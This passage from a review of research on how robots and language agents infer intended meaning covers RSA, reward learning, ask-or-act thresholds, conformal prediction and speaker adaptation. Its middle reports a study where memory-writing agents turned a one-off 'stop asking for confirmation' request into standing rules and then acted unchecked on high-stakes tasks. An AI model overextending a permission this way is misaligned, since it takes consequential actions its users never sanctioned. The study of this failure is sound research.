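| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrated any other route | That route |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Pushed it any other way | The planned motion, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | The motion so far, then standing still |

Standing still satisfies "Do not go into the water", for instance, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. The formula captures this because an order to stay put would have given that person a higher average reward. Jeon and colleagues describe the rule for language as equivalent to RSA. The structure is the same, but the RSA speaker described earlier wants the listener to have an accurate belief, whereas this speaker wants a good outcome. The difference can matter, as in the example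 of the mushroom guide who exaggerates.

The softmax rule is justified when all one knows about a person is how far their choices fall short of the best on average, because it adds no other assumptions. A traveller who picks the better of two flights 90% of the time, when the flights differ in value by one unit, loses 0.1 units on average, which corresponds to a rationality parameter of 2.2.

If the same rule covers every kind of evidence, an agent can combine the evidence by multiplying the likelihoods. Suppose the program books next month's morning flight and the traveller changes the booking to the evening one. A traveller who cares about price would do this with probability 0.1, and one who cares about stops or likes evenings would do it with probability 0.9. From the action alone, the program had given these three kinds of traveller probabilities of 0.47, 0.05 and 0.47. It now gives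 0.82 to the traveller who likes evenings. A program that had considered only price and stops would return to about 50/50 between them.

Like CLIPS, this method assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Jeon and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when people can choose how to give feedback. Someone who switches a robot off instead of correcting it has probably judged that no correction would be enough. Jeon and colleagues tested a model of this extra choice in simulated grid worlds. It helped when the simulated person weighed the alternatives and hurt otherwise. They also warn that a designer may get the set of unstated options wrong. The paper offers a way to organize reward learning, and its experiments do not include language.

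### When the request reflects a passing need

The traveller may have asked for the evening flight because of a meeting that morning. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something specific to the day determined the choice, in which case both of the original travellers would ask for the evening flight half the time. The likelihoods become 0.78 and 0.22, so the program's confidence that price matters falls from 90% to 78%. If the traveller makes the same kind of choice on three separate trips, that confidence rises to 98%.

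None of the three papers models how long a preference lasts. Lin and colleagues' customers keep the same weights for all six rounds, and the mushrooms never change in value. Inferring the horizon doesn't solve the problem either, because the horizon is how far ahead the speaker was thinking, and a person can sincerely describe a preference that will last only a week.

More recent work mostly replaces the explicit calculation with language models. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) use a flight task where the model sees which of three flights a user chose in each round and must predict the next choice. A small model trained to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% when trained on the users' true choices and near chance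 without either kind of training. This is plausibly because the Bayesian assistant's guesses show what a few observations justify, while the true choices also depend on facts the model could not have known. The task involves no spoken requests, so it tests only the inference from choices.

Without such training, language models can infer too little or too much from evidence about a user. *BayesBench* (2026) found that models could infer a user's type from film ratings alone, but smaller models learned too little from the evidence and larger ones could overreact when it was skewed. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models were better at following preferences users had stated than related ones they had to infer for a new situation.

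The opposite failure, applying a request too widely, can do more damage. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied language agents that write notes to themselves for later sessions. Users asked the agents to stop seeking confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. Across five models, 69 to 94% of the resulting notes stated a standing rule, and of 599 notes rated for scope, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. Even "you should prioritize speed here" mostly became a lasting goal, with only 32 of 575 notes tying it to the task at hand.

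The agents then faced simulated high-stakes tasks where they should have checked first. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without checking less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81% of cases and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the type of task. The rates were about as high in everyday tasks as in coding, although the agents had formed the notes only during coding. Liang and colleagues chose tasks where the remembered preference did not apply, so the rates don't show how often such notes cause harm or help in ordinary use.

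In the mushroom game's terms, the agents treated an instruction with a horizon of one choice as a description that applies indefinitely. Better notes would fix only part of this, because agents that received the full transcript of the original conversation still acted without checking in 10 to 60% of cases.

Users also resent having to repeat themselves, so making the agent remember less is not a satisfactory answer. *TellOnce* (2026) presents a method that carries a coding agent's corrections into later tasks. On one benchmark, its rate of violating users' earlier requirements was 34.7% with one model and 39.2% with another, compared with 73.6% and 81.5% for the best rival method. Task scores were about the same. An agent can also learn preferences by observing behaviour. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) recovers a user's preferences from a handful of demonstrations, which give the agent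 more than one occasion to learn from, and uses them to interpret underspecified instructions in new scenes.

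## Acting, waiting or asking when the meaning is still uncertain

Inference gives a robot probabilities for the possible meanings of an instruction, but the robot still has to decide what to do. The booking program could have asked the traveller whether price or time of day mattered more, and CLIPS could have asked which gem the person wanted, but neither method lets the system ask questions. A robot that can talk can act on the most likely reading, choose an action that is acceptable under several readings, wait for more words, or ask.

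### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a right result and loses 10 for a wrong one. A question costs 5 points and always gets a correct answer. These are the payoffs that Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, set for a block-building benchmark. If the robot's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing is worth

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

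Asking is worth 10 − 5 = 5, whatever $p$ is. Acting and asking are worth the same at $p = 0.75$, so the robot should ask when its confidence is below 0.75 and act when it is above.

In the blue-square scene, a pragmatic listener with $\beta$ at 1 gave the square a probability of 0.60 after hearing "the blue one". Reaching for it is worth 2 points, so the robot should ask. With $\beta$ at 4, the probability was 0.89 and reaching is worth 7.8 points, so the robot should act. Whether it should ask or act on the same words in the same scene depends on how carefully it assumes people choose their words.

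The threshold moves with the stakes. Let $R$ be the gain from a right result, $L$ the loss from a wrong one and $c$ the cost of a question. With probability $1-p$, a robot that guesses suffers the loss and also misses the gain, so it should ask when

$$(1-p)(R+L) > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{R+L}$$

With $R$ at 10 and $c$ at 5, a costlier mistake pushes the threshold towards certainty:

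| Loss from a wrong result | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.875 |
| 90 | 0.95 |
| 490 | 0.99 |

A robot therefore needs different confidence thresholds for different actions. It can hand over a fork when it is 80% sure, but it should be much surer before it puts a bowl that might be metal in the microwave. The threshold also rises when the penalty for asking is smaller. With the original payoffs but a penalty of 1 point instead of 5, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. Unreliable answers lower the threshold. If the penalty is 5 points and the robot follows an answer that is right only 90% of the time, asking earns 3 points on average and the threshold falls to 65%.

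### Actions that fit several readings

The $p$ in these formulas is the probability that the action turns out right, which can be well above the probability of any one reading. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person who wants a soda may be happy with either the Coke or the Sprite on the table. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.5 to "any soda will do", 0.3 to "Coke" and 0.2 to "Sprite". A Coke is then right with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the robot should bring one without asking.

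The red-door puzzle shows how to calculate the value of a question when some action is safe under every reading. The person wanted the blue gem with probability 0.7 and the green one with probability 0.3. Without asking, the robot did best to open the safer door, at an expected cost of 13.4 units. A robot that first learned which gem the person wanted could open the risky door for the blue gem, at a cost of 10, and the safer door for the green one, at a cost of 12. Its expected cost would be 10.6, so the answer is worth 2.8 units, and the robot should ask only if a question costs less than that. If the safer door led only to the green gem, and losing the blue gem also counted as a cost of 100, the answer would be worth 26.4 units.

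The uncertainty about the goal is the same in both versions. A question is useful only to the extent that its answer could change what the robot does.

### Choosing what to ask

Once a robot has decided to ask, it must choose a question. In *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, Tellex, Thaker and colleagues have the robot choose the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, which is 0 bits when one option is certain and 1 bit when there are two equally likely options.

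Suppose a person asks for "the mug", and the robot assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the four mugs in view, which gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Asking "Do you mean the red one?" about the likeliest mug removes 0.97 bits on average. Asking the same question about the least likely mug removes only 0.47, because the answer will usually be no. "Which mug?" could remove all 1.85 bits if the robot understands the reply. In later tests of this approach, a robot understood commands more accurately than earlier systems and asked fewer questions than when it chose them by simpler methods.

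Entropy doesn't account for payoffs, though. Suppose the instruction is "put the cup on the tray", with two identical cups and two trays. The robot is evenly split between the cups (1 bit) and gives one tray a probability of 0.7 (0.88 bits). If it only maximized information, it would ask which cup, even though either would do. Asking about the tray is more useful because the person may care which one the robot uses.

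### Wording the robot's own request

The threshold of 0.75 holds only if the person understands the question and answers it correctly, which depends partly on how the robot phrases it. Under the same payoffs, an ambiguous question that gets the right answer half the time is worth −5 points, the same as guessing at a confidence of 0.25.

In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) had a robot ask for help aloud when it detected a failure it could not recover from, with requests such as "Please give me the white table leg that is on the black table." To choose its words, the robot used a model built to interpret people's language by linking phrases to objects and actions. It used this model in reverse, searching for words that a person would interpret as a request for the help it needed.

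In the terms of RSA, the robot is now the pragmatic speaker. Suppose it needs a white leg lying on a black table, and there is also a white leg on the floor and a black leg on the same table. A literal listener would find the right leg with these probabilities:

| Request | Probability of the right leg |
|---|---|
| "Give me a table leg" | 0.33 |
| "Give me the white leg" | 0.50 |
| "Give me the leg on the black table" | 0.50 |
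| "Give me the white leg on the black table" | 1.00 |

The longest request needs its extra words because there is another leg on the floor; without that leg, "the white leg" would be enough. A fixed phrase like "Please help me" cannot adapt to the scene in this way. Tellex and colleagues compared generated requests with fixed ones in an online evaluation and a study with a working robot, and found that people helped more effectively when the robot generated its own wording.

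The method depends on an accurate listener model. If the person would call the white leg "cream", the robot will overestimate how clear its request is. People may also draw conclusions from the question itself, such as what the robot can do, and the payoffs don't account for this.

### Asking when more than one option survives

The threshold is only as good as the probabilities the robot compares with it. Language models can produce a probability for every option, but nobody guarantees that an option with a probability of 0.8 is right 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues work around this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

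1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction and proposes four next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff.
4. If one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The cutoff comes from a calibration set, a collection of scenarios whose right answers the researchers know. Suppose there are 19 scenarios and the designer will tolerate failure 15% of the time. The program looks up the probability the model assigned to the right answer in each scenario and sets the cutoff at the third lowest. If a new scenario comes from the same source, the probability of its right answer is equally likely to land at any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it falls below the cutoff in at most 3 cases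 out of 20. Whenever the right answer meets the cutoff, the robot either carries it out or lets the person pick it. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and adjusted the cutoff so the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.12 and the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave", with a plastic and a metal bowl on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.8 and the metal one 0.14, both are above the cutoff and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl has 0.8 and each of the other four options has 0.05, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking. The payoff rule would treat these cases alike, since the best guess has the same probability in both.

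Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked and with one that used the same probabilities without calibration. The uncalibrated robot added options in order of probability until their total passed a set level. They tuned that level so that this robot would plan as well as KnowNo. The tasks were sorting toy food by a simulated person's partly hidden preferences and doing a set of kitchen chores.

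| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, uncalibrated | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, uncalibrated | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | never |

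KnowNo met its targets for planning with fewer questions, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, partly because the researchers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose. The language models are also from 2023, and a better model should need fewer questions. KnowNo needed more questions with GPT-3.5, a weaker model that was biased towards options D and E. It still planned correctly 87% of the time in the kitchen, but it asked in 86% of tasks.

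The guarantee assumes that the scene description is correct and that the robot can carry out its plan, but the robot completed well under 85% of the kitchen tasks. It also assumes that people answer faithfully and that future scenarios resemble the calibration set. It sets a single error rate for all mistakes, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting an ordinary bowl in the wrong place. A designer who wants the payoff table's higher thresholds for dangerous actions would have to calibrate those separately.

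### Committing before the sentence ends

KnowNo decides once it has the whole instruction. Someone who is still talking may be about to answer the robot's question unprompted, and waiting only takes time. But waiting for the end of the sentence can waste that time. *EarlyCommit* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of an instruction that begins "could you grab the red cup" and continues for another 15 words, partly to explain that the cup is on the left, beside a laptop. If there is only one red cup, a human helper knows after the first six words which object to reach for, with more than four seconds of speech still to come.

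EarlyCommit is a program that scores every object on the table after each word. From the second word on, it commits to the most likely object as soon as that object's probability reaches a threshold. Until then it waits, and if it hasn't committed by the end of the sentence, the robot asks. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot acts as if the difference in value between a right and a wrong result were ten times the penalty for asking a question.

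Using the same confidence threshold while the person is talking and after they stop is a simplification, because the sensible threshold drops when the sentence ends. Under the original payoffs, if waiting for another word loses 0.2 points and that word is sure to make the meaning clear, the robot should wait unless it is 99% sure. Once the person has stopped talking, 75% is enough for it to act.

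The scoring model is a literal listener. Khan trained a text classifier on generated instructions, with a target after each word that was split evenly among all the objects that still fitted, so the model doesn't account for what the speaker could have said instead. After "the blue one", the target would be 50/50 between the square and the circle, so an agent using the model would ask, whereas a pragmatic listener with $\beta = 4$ would act.

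On instructions made of familiar words, EarlyCommit committed to the right object 99.8% of the time, made no mistakes, and saved 0.79 seconds per instruction. Plain keyword matching did equally well. The two differed when the test used unfamiliar synonyms (such as "crimson" for "red"), simulated speech-recognition errors and fillers. With all three together, keyword matching committed correctly on 30% of the instructions that had a single right answer and never wrongly, while EarlyCommit committed correctly on 59% and wrongly on 5%. EarlyCommit needed about 35 milliseconds or less per word. Khan tested it on text rather than sound, without users or a physical robot, so the risks of a robot arm that starts moving while someone is speaking remain unmeasured.

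### When the probabilities are badly calibrated

If a robot is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time, it will act and earn 2 points on average, when asking would have earned 5. If it is 60% confident but right 90% of the time, it will ask and earn 5 points, when acting would have earned 8 on average. Both robots lose 3 points per instruction in this example, but the overconfident robot's loss grows with the penalty for a mistake.

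EarlyCommit corrects its raw probabilities with a temperature, a number that divides their logarithms before the program rescales them to add up to one. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. Khan fitted the temperature twice and got 0.61 on words that had also appeared in the training data and 5.29 on words the model had never seen. If the raw probabilities of two objects are 0.98 and 0.02, the first temperature raises 0.98 to 0.998 and the second lowers it to 0.68. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot would commit at the first temperature and keep waiting at the second.

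The temperature fitted on familiar words looked better on familiar language but tripled the wrong commitments on unfamiliar language. There, the program was right on only 82% of the prefixes to which it gave an average probability of 0.997. The table applies the payoffs from the start of this section to Khan's results on unfamiliar language, assuming that whenever the program doesn't commit, it asks a question and gets a correct answer.

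| Method | Correct | Wrong | Asks | Average score, mistake costs 10 | Average score, mistake costs 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 30.2% | 0% | 69.8% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| EarlyCommit, fitted on unseen words | 59.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| EarlyCommit, fitted on familiar words | 65.0% | 15.2% | 19.8% | 6.0 | −6.2 |
| Always asking | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Bad calibration is enough to make the learned model worse than keyword matching when mistakes carry a small penalty. When the penalty is large, even the well-fitted version does worse than a robot that always asks. Khan found that raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95, the value the formula recommends for a penalty of 90, changed no decisions, because the program's probabilities jump past both values at the same word, including when the program is wrong. For applications that need a stricter guarantee, Khan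 suggests replacing the threshold with a method that controls the error rate statistically.

A pragmatic listener can also be miscalibrated because its probabilities depend on its speaker model. If the robot assumes a $\beta$ of 4 but people choose their words as if it were 1, "the blue one" means the square 60% of the time, while the robot gives the square a probability of 0.89. Conformal prediction would catch this, since it can use probabilities from any source, not only a language model. In a calibration set of such requests, the right object would often be the circle, which the robot had given a probability of only 0.11. The cutoff would fall to 0.11, both objects would stay in the prediction set, and the robot would ask. This requires the people in the calibration set to talk like the people the robot will serve.

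## When the speaker is not the one the model assumes

A robot can misjudge a speaker by reading too much into carelessly chosen words or by taking carefully chosen words too literally.

In the blue-square scene, a careful speaker ($\beta = 4$) who says "the blue one" means the square 89% of the time. A careless speaker, who says any word that is true of the object, means the square only half the time. With 10 points for a right result, −10 for a wrong one and 5 for asking first, a robot that trusts the wording reaches for the square, and a literal listener asks:

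| Speaker | Robot trusts the wording | Robot asks |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7.8 | 5 |
| Careless | 0 | 5 |

The robot loses 5 points here by reading too much into the words and 2.8 by reading too little. If it could not ask, overreading would lose nothing, because a literal listener would have to guess at random between the two blue objects. Overreading loses points again if the robot has a good prior. If people want the circle twice as often as either square, a careless speaker who says "the blue one" means the circle two times in three, but a robot that expects a careful speaker still reaches for the blue square.

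### A robot that expects to be taught

The same problem arises when a robot learns from people's actions. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) modelled a person who picks informative actions, knowing that a robot is trying to work out the goal, and a robot that expects this.

In a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot believes the goal is salad. Salad needs spinach and soup doesn't. On the second turn, the person waits. A robot that assumes people act as if the robot already knew the recipe fails to infer from this that the goal is soup. A robot that expects the person to teach it reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

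Fisac and colleagues then simulated games with four recipes and calculated how often the pair cooked the right one:

| Rationality parameter of the person | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | Always picks the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person doesn't teach, robot doesn't expect it | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Person teaches, robot expects it | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

Teaching more than doubles the success rate at $\beta = 5$, but barely helps when the person is erratic. In both rows, though, the simulated person behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts.

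Two parties who both reason in this way can still interpret the same signal differently. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the red object works perfectly well if both sides expect it. People pair each button with the object of the same colour, but neither pairing is mathematically better.

### Which mismatch costs more

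In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared the two kinds of mismatch. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, an ordinary walker is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement.

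Suppose the person takes the pavement, and the robot initially thought the two rules equally likely. A literal robot, which expects an ordinary walker, gives a probability of 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. A robot that expects a teacher is certain of it. Under the payoffs above, the literal robot asks and the other one acts. Averaged over both rules, they earn:

| Person | Literal robot | Robot that expects teaching |
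|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 7.5 | 10 |
| Just walks | 6.25 | 5 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four combinations come out in this order, from 10 down to 5, in every game where the person and the robot share one payoff, although some of them may tie. The proof has three steps:

1. With a teacher, the robot that expects teaching does at least as well as the literal robot, because its strategy is the best response to a teacher.
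2. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as an ordinary walker, because the teacher chooses actions to suit that robot.
3. With an ordinary walker, the literal robot does at least as well as the robot that expects teaching, because its strategy is the best response to an ordinary walker.

A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a robot that expects teaching but is paired with someone who just walks. However, which robot is better to build also depends on how often people teach. In the grass example, the robot that expects teaching loses 1.25 points when the person just walks, while the literal robot loses 2.5 points when the person teaches. The robot that expects teaching therefore scores higher on average if more than a third of people teach.

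The stronger reason to prefer a literal robot comes from human data. Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules for a robot to infer. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would also get the learner's points. These teachers visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles.

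As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with teachers. The literal robot also did slightly better with human teachers than the robot that expected teaching, though the difference wasn't significant. With simulated teachers, who followed the model exactly, the robot that expected teaching did better.

One explanation is that some people in the teaching group did not really teach. The teaching model described 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the robot that expected teaching fell to 90% accuracy, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. But 90% would still have beaten the literal robot, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead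 of relying on people to teach them well.

Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help either. A blend of the two models predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but a robot that used it inferred the rules no more accurately. Milli and Dragan give a small numerical example of how this can happen, which works just as well with drinks. Suppose a robot hears nine requests, three from people who want coffee and six from people who want tea:

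| Person wants | Says "coffee" | Says "something hot" | Says "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tea | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A speaker model that matches these frequencies exactly has both groups saying "something hot" a third of the time. If the robot uses this model with equal priors, it gives tea a probability of 1/2 when it hears the phrase, although two of the three people who said it wanted tea. With a less accurate speaker model, in which tea drinkers say "something hot" two thirds of the time, the robot gives tea the correct probability of 2/3. The equal priors are also wrong, since twice as many people wanted tea, and the two errors cancel. A designer who corrects only the speaker model can therefore make the robot's inferences worse.

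### How people adjust to a speaker

Human listeners adjust their assumptions to suit the speaker. In Grodner and Sedivy's (2011) eye-tracking study, listeners who heard "pick up the tall cup" looked at the tall cup sooner if a shorter one was also in view, but not when the speaker kept describing things badly. The experimenters had also told listeners that this speaker had an impairment that caused language and social problems, but had said nothing special about the other speaker.

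The description may have mattered less than the speaker's behaviour. Wu and Cai report that Gardner and colleagues (2021) left the description out, and the inference still could not be detected when the speaker described things badly. They also cite a study of a speaker who looked in a refrigerator and said "there are bananas and apples", omitting the pears. People were about twice as likely to attribute the omission to inability rather than unwillingness when the speaker was non-native. A robot should probably also allow for inability when a non-native speaker leaves something out.

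Listeners' prior beliefs about a speaker also affect how they interpret a message. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, found that people were less likely to infer an implied meaning from an ambiguous message if it came from a child rather than an adult. Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, reports that people who did infer one from a child's message tended to be less sure of it. People interpreted a message literally more often when they thought it came from ChatGPT than from an adult, although they rated ChatGPT's pragmatic ability very highly.

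But people often have to learn from experience what a speaker is like. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had 96 people play a reference game with two speakers. One speaker chose messages pragmatically and the other picked a true message at random. In 24 rounds with each speaker, the message fitted two images. It was the only message available for one image, but the speaker could have used a second message for the other.

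As in Franke and Degen's easy displays, even a random speaker's message is informative in such a round. Here, when the random speaker sends it, the first image is the target in two cases out of three. Participants mostly chose the first image with both speakers, which was the best choice in both cases, but their confidence rose over time with the pragmatic speaker and fell with the random one. With the payoffs above, a robot should act on the pragmatic speaker's message but ask the random speaker for clarification, because a 2/3 chance of being right is below the threshold of 0.75.

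People do not seem to reach that two thirds by calculation. When Mayn told participants that a simple program was picking true descriptions at random, most of them interpreted its messages literally and ignored the other messages it could have sent.

### Inferring what kind of speaker it is

Mayn models this adjustment by adding the kind of speaker, $k$, to RSA as another unknown:

$$P(m, k \mid u) \propto P_k(u \mid m) \times P(m) \times P(k)$$

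The listener considers that the speaker may be literal, picking any true utterance at random, or pragmatic, and updates the probability of each during the interaction.

In the blue-square scene, suppose the robot thinks the careful speaker ($\beta = 4$) and the careless one are equally likely. When it hears "the blue one", it gives the square a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.89 if it knew the speaker was careful and 0.50 if it knew the speaker was careless. It therefore asks which object the person meant. If the person says the circle, the robot raises its probability that they are careless to 0.89 and will keep asking about such requests.

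If the speaker says "the blue one" and means the square, the robot learns nothing about whether the speaker is careful, because careful and careless speakers both call the square "blue" half the time. It learns to trust the speaker from requests that are already clear, such as "the circle". A careful speaker who wants the circle says this 94% of the time, and a careless one says it half the time. After hearing "the circle" twice, the robot gives the square a probability of 0.76 when the speaker says "the blue one", just enough to act without asking.

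Human listeners do not update quite like this. Mayn found that they adapted in rounds where the message was ambiguous to them but unambiguous from the speaker's point of view. She concludes that people sometimes judge a speaker by their own interpretation instead of by what the speaker did, especially when taking the speaker's perspective is hard. In her model, differences between listeners come from their prior expectations of speakers and from how far they generalize from one speaker to the next.

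Inferring the kind of speaker can bring only limited gains if the listener's vocabulary is imperfect. In the 2024 simulations by Naszádi and colleagues described earlier, the experimenters fixed how deeply each speaker and listener reasoned. One speaker wrote for a literal listener and the other, more tersely, for a pragmatic one:

| Listener | Terse speaker | Wordier speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80.5% | 85.5% |
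| Pragmatic | 81.2% | 85.6% |

Pairing the terse speaker with a pragmatic listener helped much less than having the speaker say more. The wordier speaker used only about 14% more words on average, 1.24 per message compared with 1.09.

A real person may also fit neither of the speaker types the robot considers. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) identifies this problem in robots that learn from physical corrections. These robots infer which of their hypotheses is right without considering that all of them may be wrong. Suppose someone always calls a turquoise block "the green one." A robot that sees the block as blue and considers only careful and careless speakers will probably decide that this person is careless, although their wording is consistent.

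Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, let the meanings of words vary from one partner to another. In their example, a patient first asks a nurse for "the medicine for my back pain in a small blue medicine bottle" and a week later just asks for the "back meds". Their agent adjusts its language model slightly after every exchange. It also trains on the shorter phrases inside each description, so that it will recognize them later on their own. A penalty keeps the model close to ordinary usage, so that it doesn't forget how other people talk. Over repeated reference games, the agent and its human partners communicated more accurately and in fewer words.

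### Build What I Mean

Bila and colleagues tested whether language models adjust to a speaker and act on the adjustment. Their benchmark, Build What I Mean, gives a model written instructions from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, for building with coloured blocks. Each speaker gives 20 instructions. Eight are complete, six omit the colour, and six omit the number of blocks. For example, one speaker asks for three green blocks and then "a yellow stack" beside them. The natural guess is that the yellow stack also has three blocks.

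The contextual guess is always right with Pia and right in 4 of the 12 cases with Lisa. Lisa is sometimes predictable because a speaker who always defied expectations might seem deliberately uncooperative. After each round, the model sees the structure the speaker wanted.

The payoffs are the same as above, and the model may ask one question per round. Guessing earns 10 points with Pia. With Lisa, guessing loses 3.3 points on average and asking earns 5. A model with correct assumptions about both speakers would therefore never question Pia and would question Lisa about all 12 underspecified instructions.

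A model that starts out unsure can do almost as well. If the two speakers are equally likely, the first contextual guess is right with probability 2/3, so the model should ask. From the answer, it also learns whether its guess would have been right. If so, the probability that the speaker is Pia rises to 0.75, which is above the 0.625 threshold for guessing to be worthwhile. The model can then guess until its first mistake and ask from then on.

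The table compares such strategies, assuming they build without errors, with the three models Bila and colleagues tested. The models' points are calculated from their reported accuracy and question counts.

| Strategy or model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both speakers | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |
| Asks once, then follows the evidence | 1 | 11.6 | 99% | 331 |
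| Always asks when something is missing | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Never asks, always follows context | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |

None of the models questioned Lisa much more than Pia. GPT 5.1 almost never asked, although models asked about nearly every underspecified instruction in a pilot that had no penalty for questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked both speakers almost every time and still got 14% of the structures wrong, so most of its errors came when it had full information about what to build. The scores therefore partly measure building skill. The question counts also imply that the scores come from only four sessions per model.

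A separate experiment, with 30 sessions per model, replaced the questions with confidence ratings from 1 to 4. All three models got more than 95% of the complete instructions right and were confident about them with both speakers. They differed on the underspecified ones:

| Model | Followed context with Pia | Followed context with Lisa | Confidence with Pia minus confidence with Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
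| GPT 5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 0.1 |

GPT 5.1 distinguished the speakers most clearly in its ratings but asked the fewest questions when given the option. Gemini 2.5 Pro remained distrustful when it moved from Lisa to Pia. Bila and colleagues chose the models partly for their sensitivity to ambiguity, leaving out Llama-3-70B and Grok 4.1, which gave top ratings whatever the instruction. The tested models may therefore be more sensitive to ambiguity than most. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the results may not hold for current ones.

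Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues (2026) had people build structures from the same instructions. Participants' confidence fell over time with the literal speaker and rose with the pragmatic one, although Mayn notes that some people did not adapt at all. The gap in confidence between the two speakers was larger for people than for any of the models. Participants could also type questions, although they got no answers. The half who did so at least once (40 people) asked questions about 37.1% of the literal speaker's instructions and 27.5% of the pragmatic speaker's. Asking took only the effort of typing, so these rates don't show whether participants would have managed the benchmark's payoffs well.

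At the end of each session in the rating experiment, Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers. All three models judged Pia easier to follow, but they attributed this to Lisa leaving out more information. In fact, each speaker left something out in 12 of her 20 instructions, and Lisa was harder to follow because her omissions were harder to infer from context.

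## Filling in the unsaid without a speaker model

A speaker model takes work to build and can be wrong, so some systems leave it out. They directly estimate the posterior in Bayes' rule, the probability of an intention given the words and the situation, without working out how likely a speaker with each intention would be to say those words. An engineer can write rules that link words to intentions, or a neural network can learn the link from examples.

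RSA recalculates its answer whenever the scene or the vocabulary changes. If the robot learns that the person has no word for the circle, "the blue one" no longer favors the square. A rule or a network gets the new case right only if its author or its training data covered something similar.

### Rules for familiar phrasings

Williams, Núñez and colleagues explain in *A Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Approach to Understanding Indirect Speech Acts* that a robot cannot observe how often people have each intention. It would also need a table of probabilities for every combination of intention and context, and it is unclear where those numbers would come from. They concluded that the speaker's side of Bayes' rule is at least as hard to obtain as the probability of an intention given an utterance, so they wrote rules that go directly from utterance to intention.

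In *Going Beyond Literal Command-Based Instructions* (2015), Williams, Briggs and colleagues gave a mobile robot eight such rules. One of them covers statements of need:

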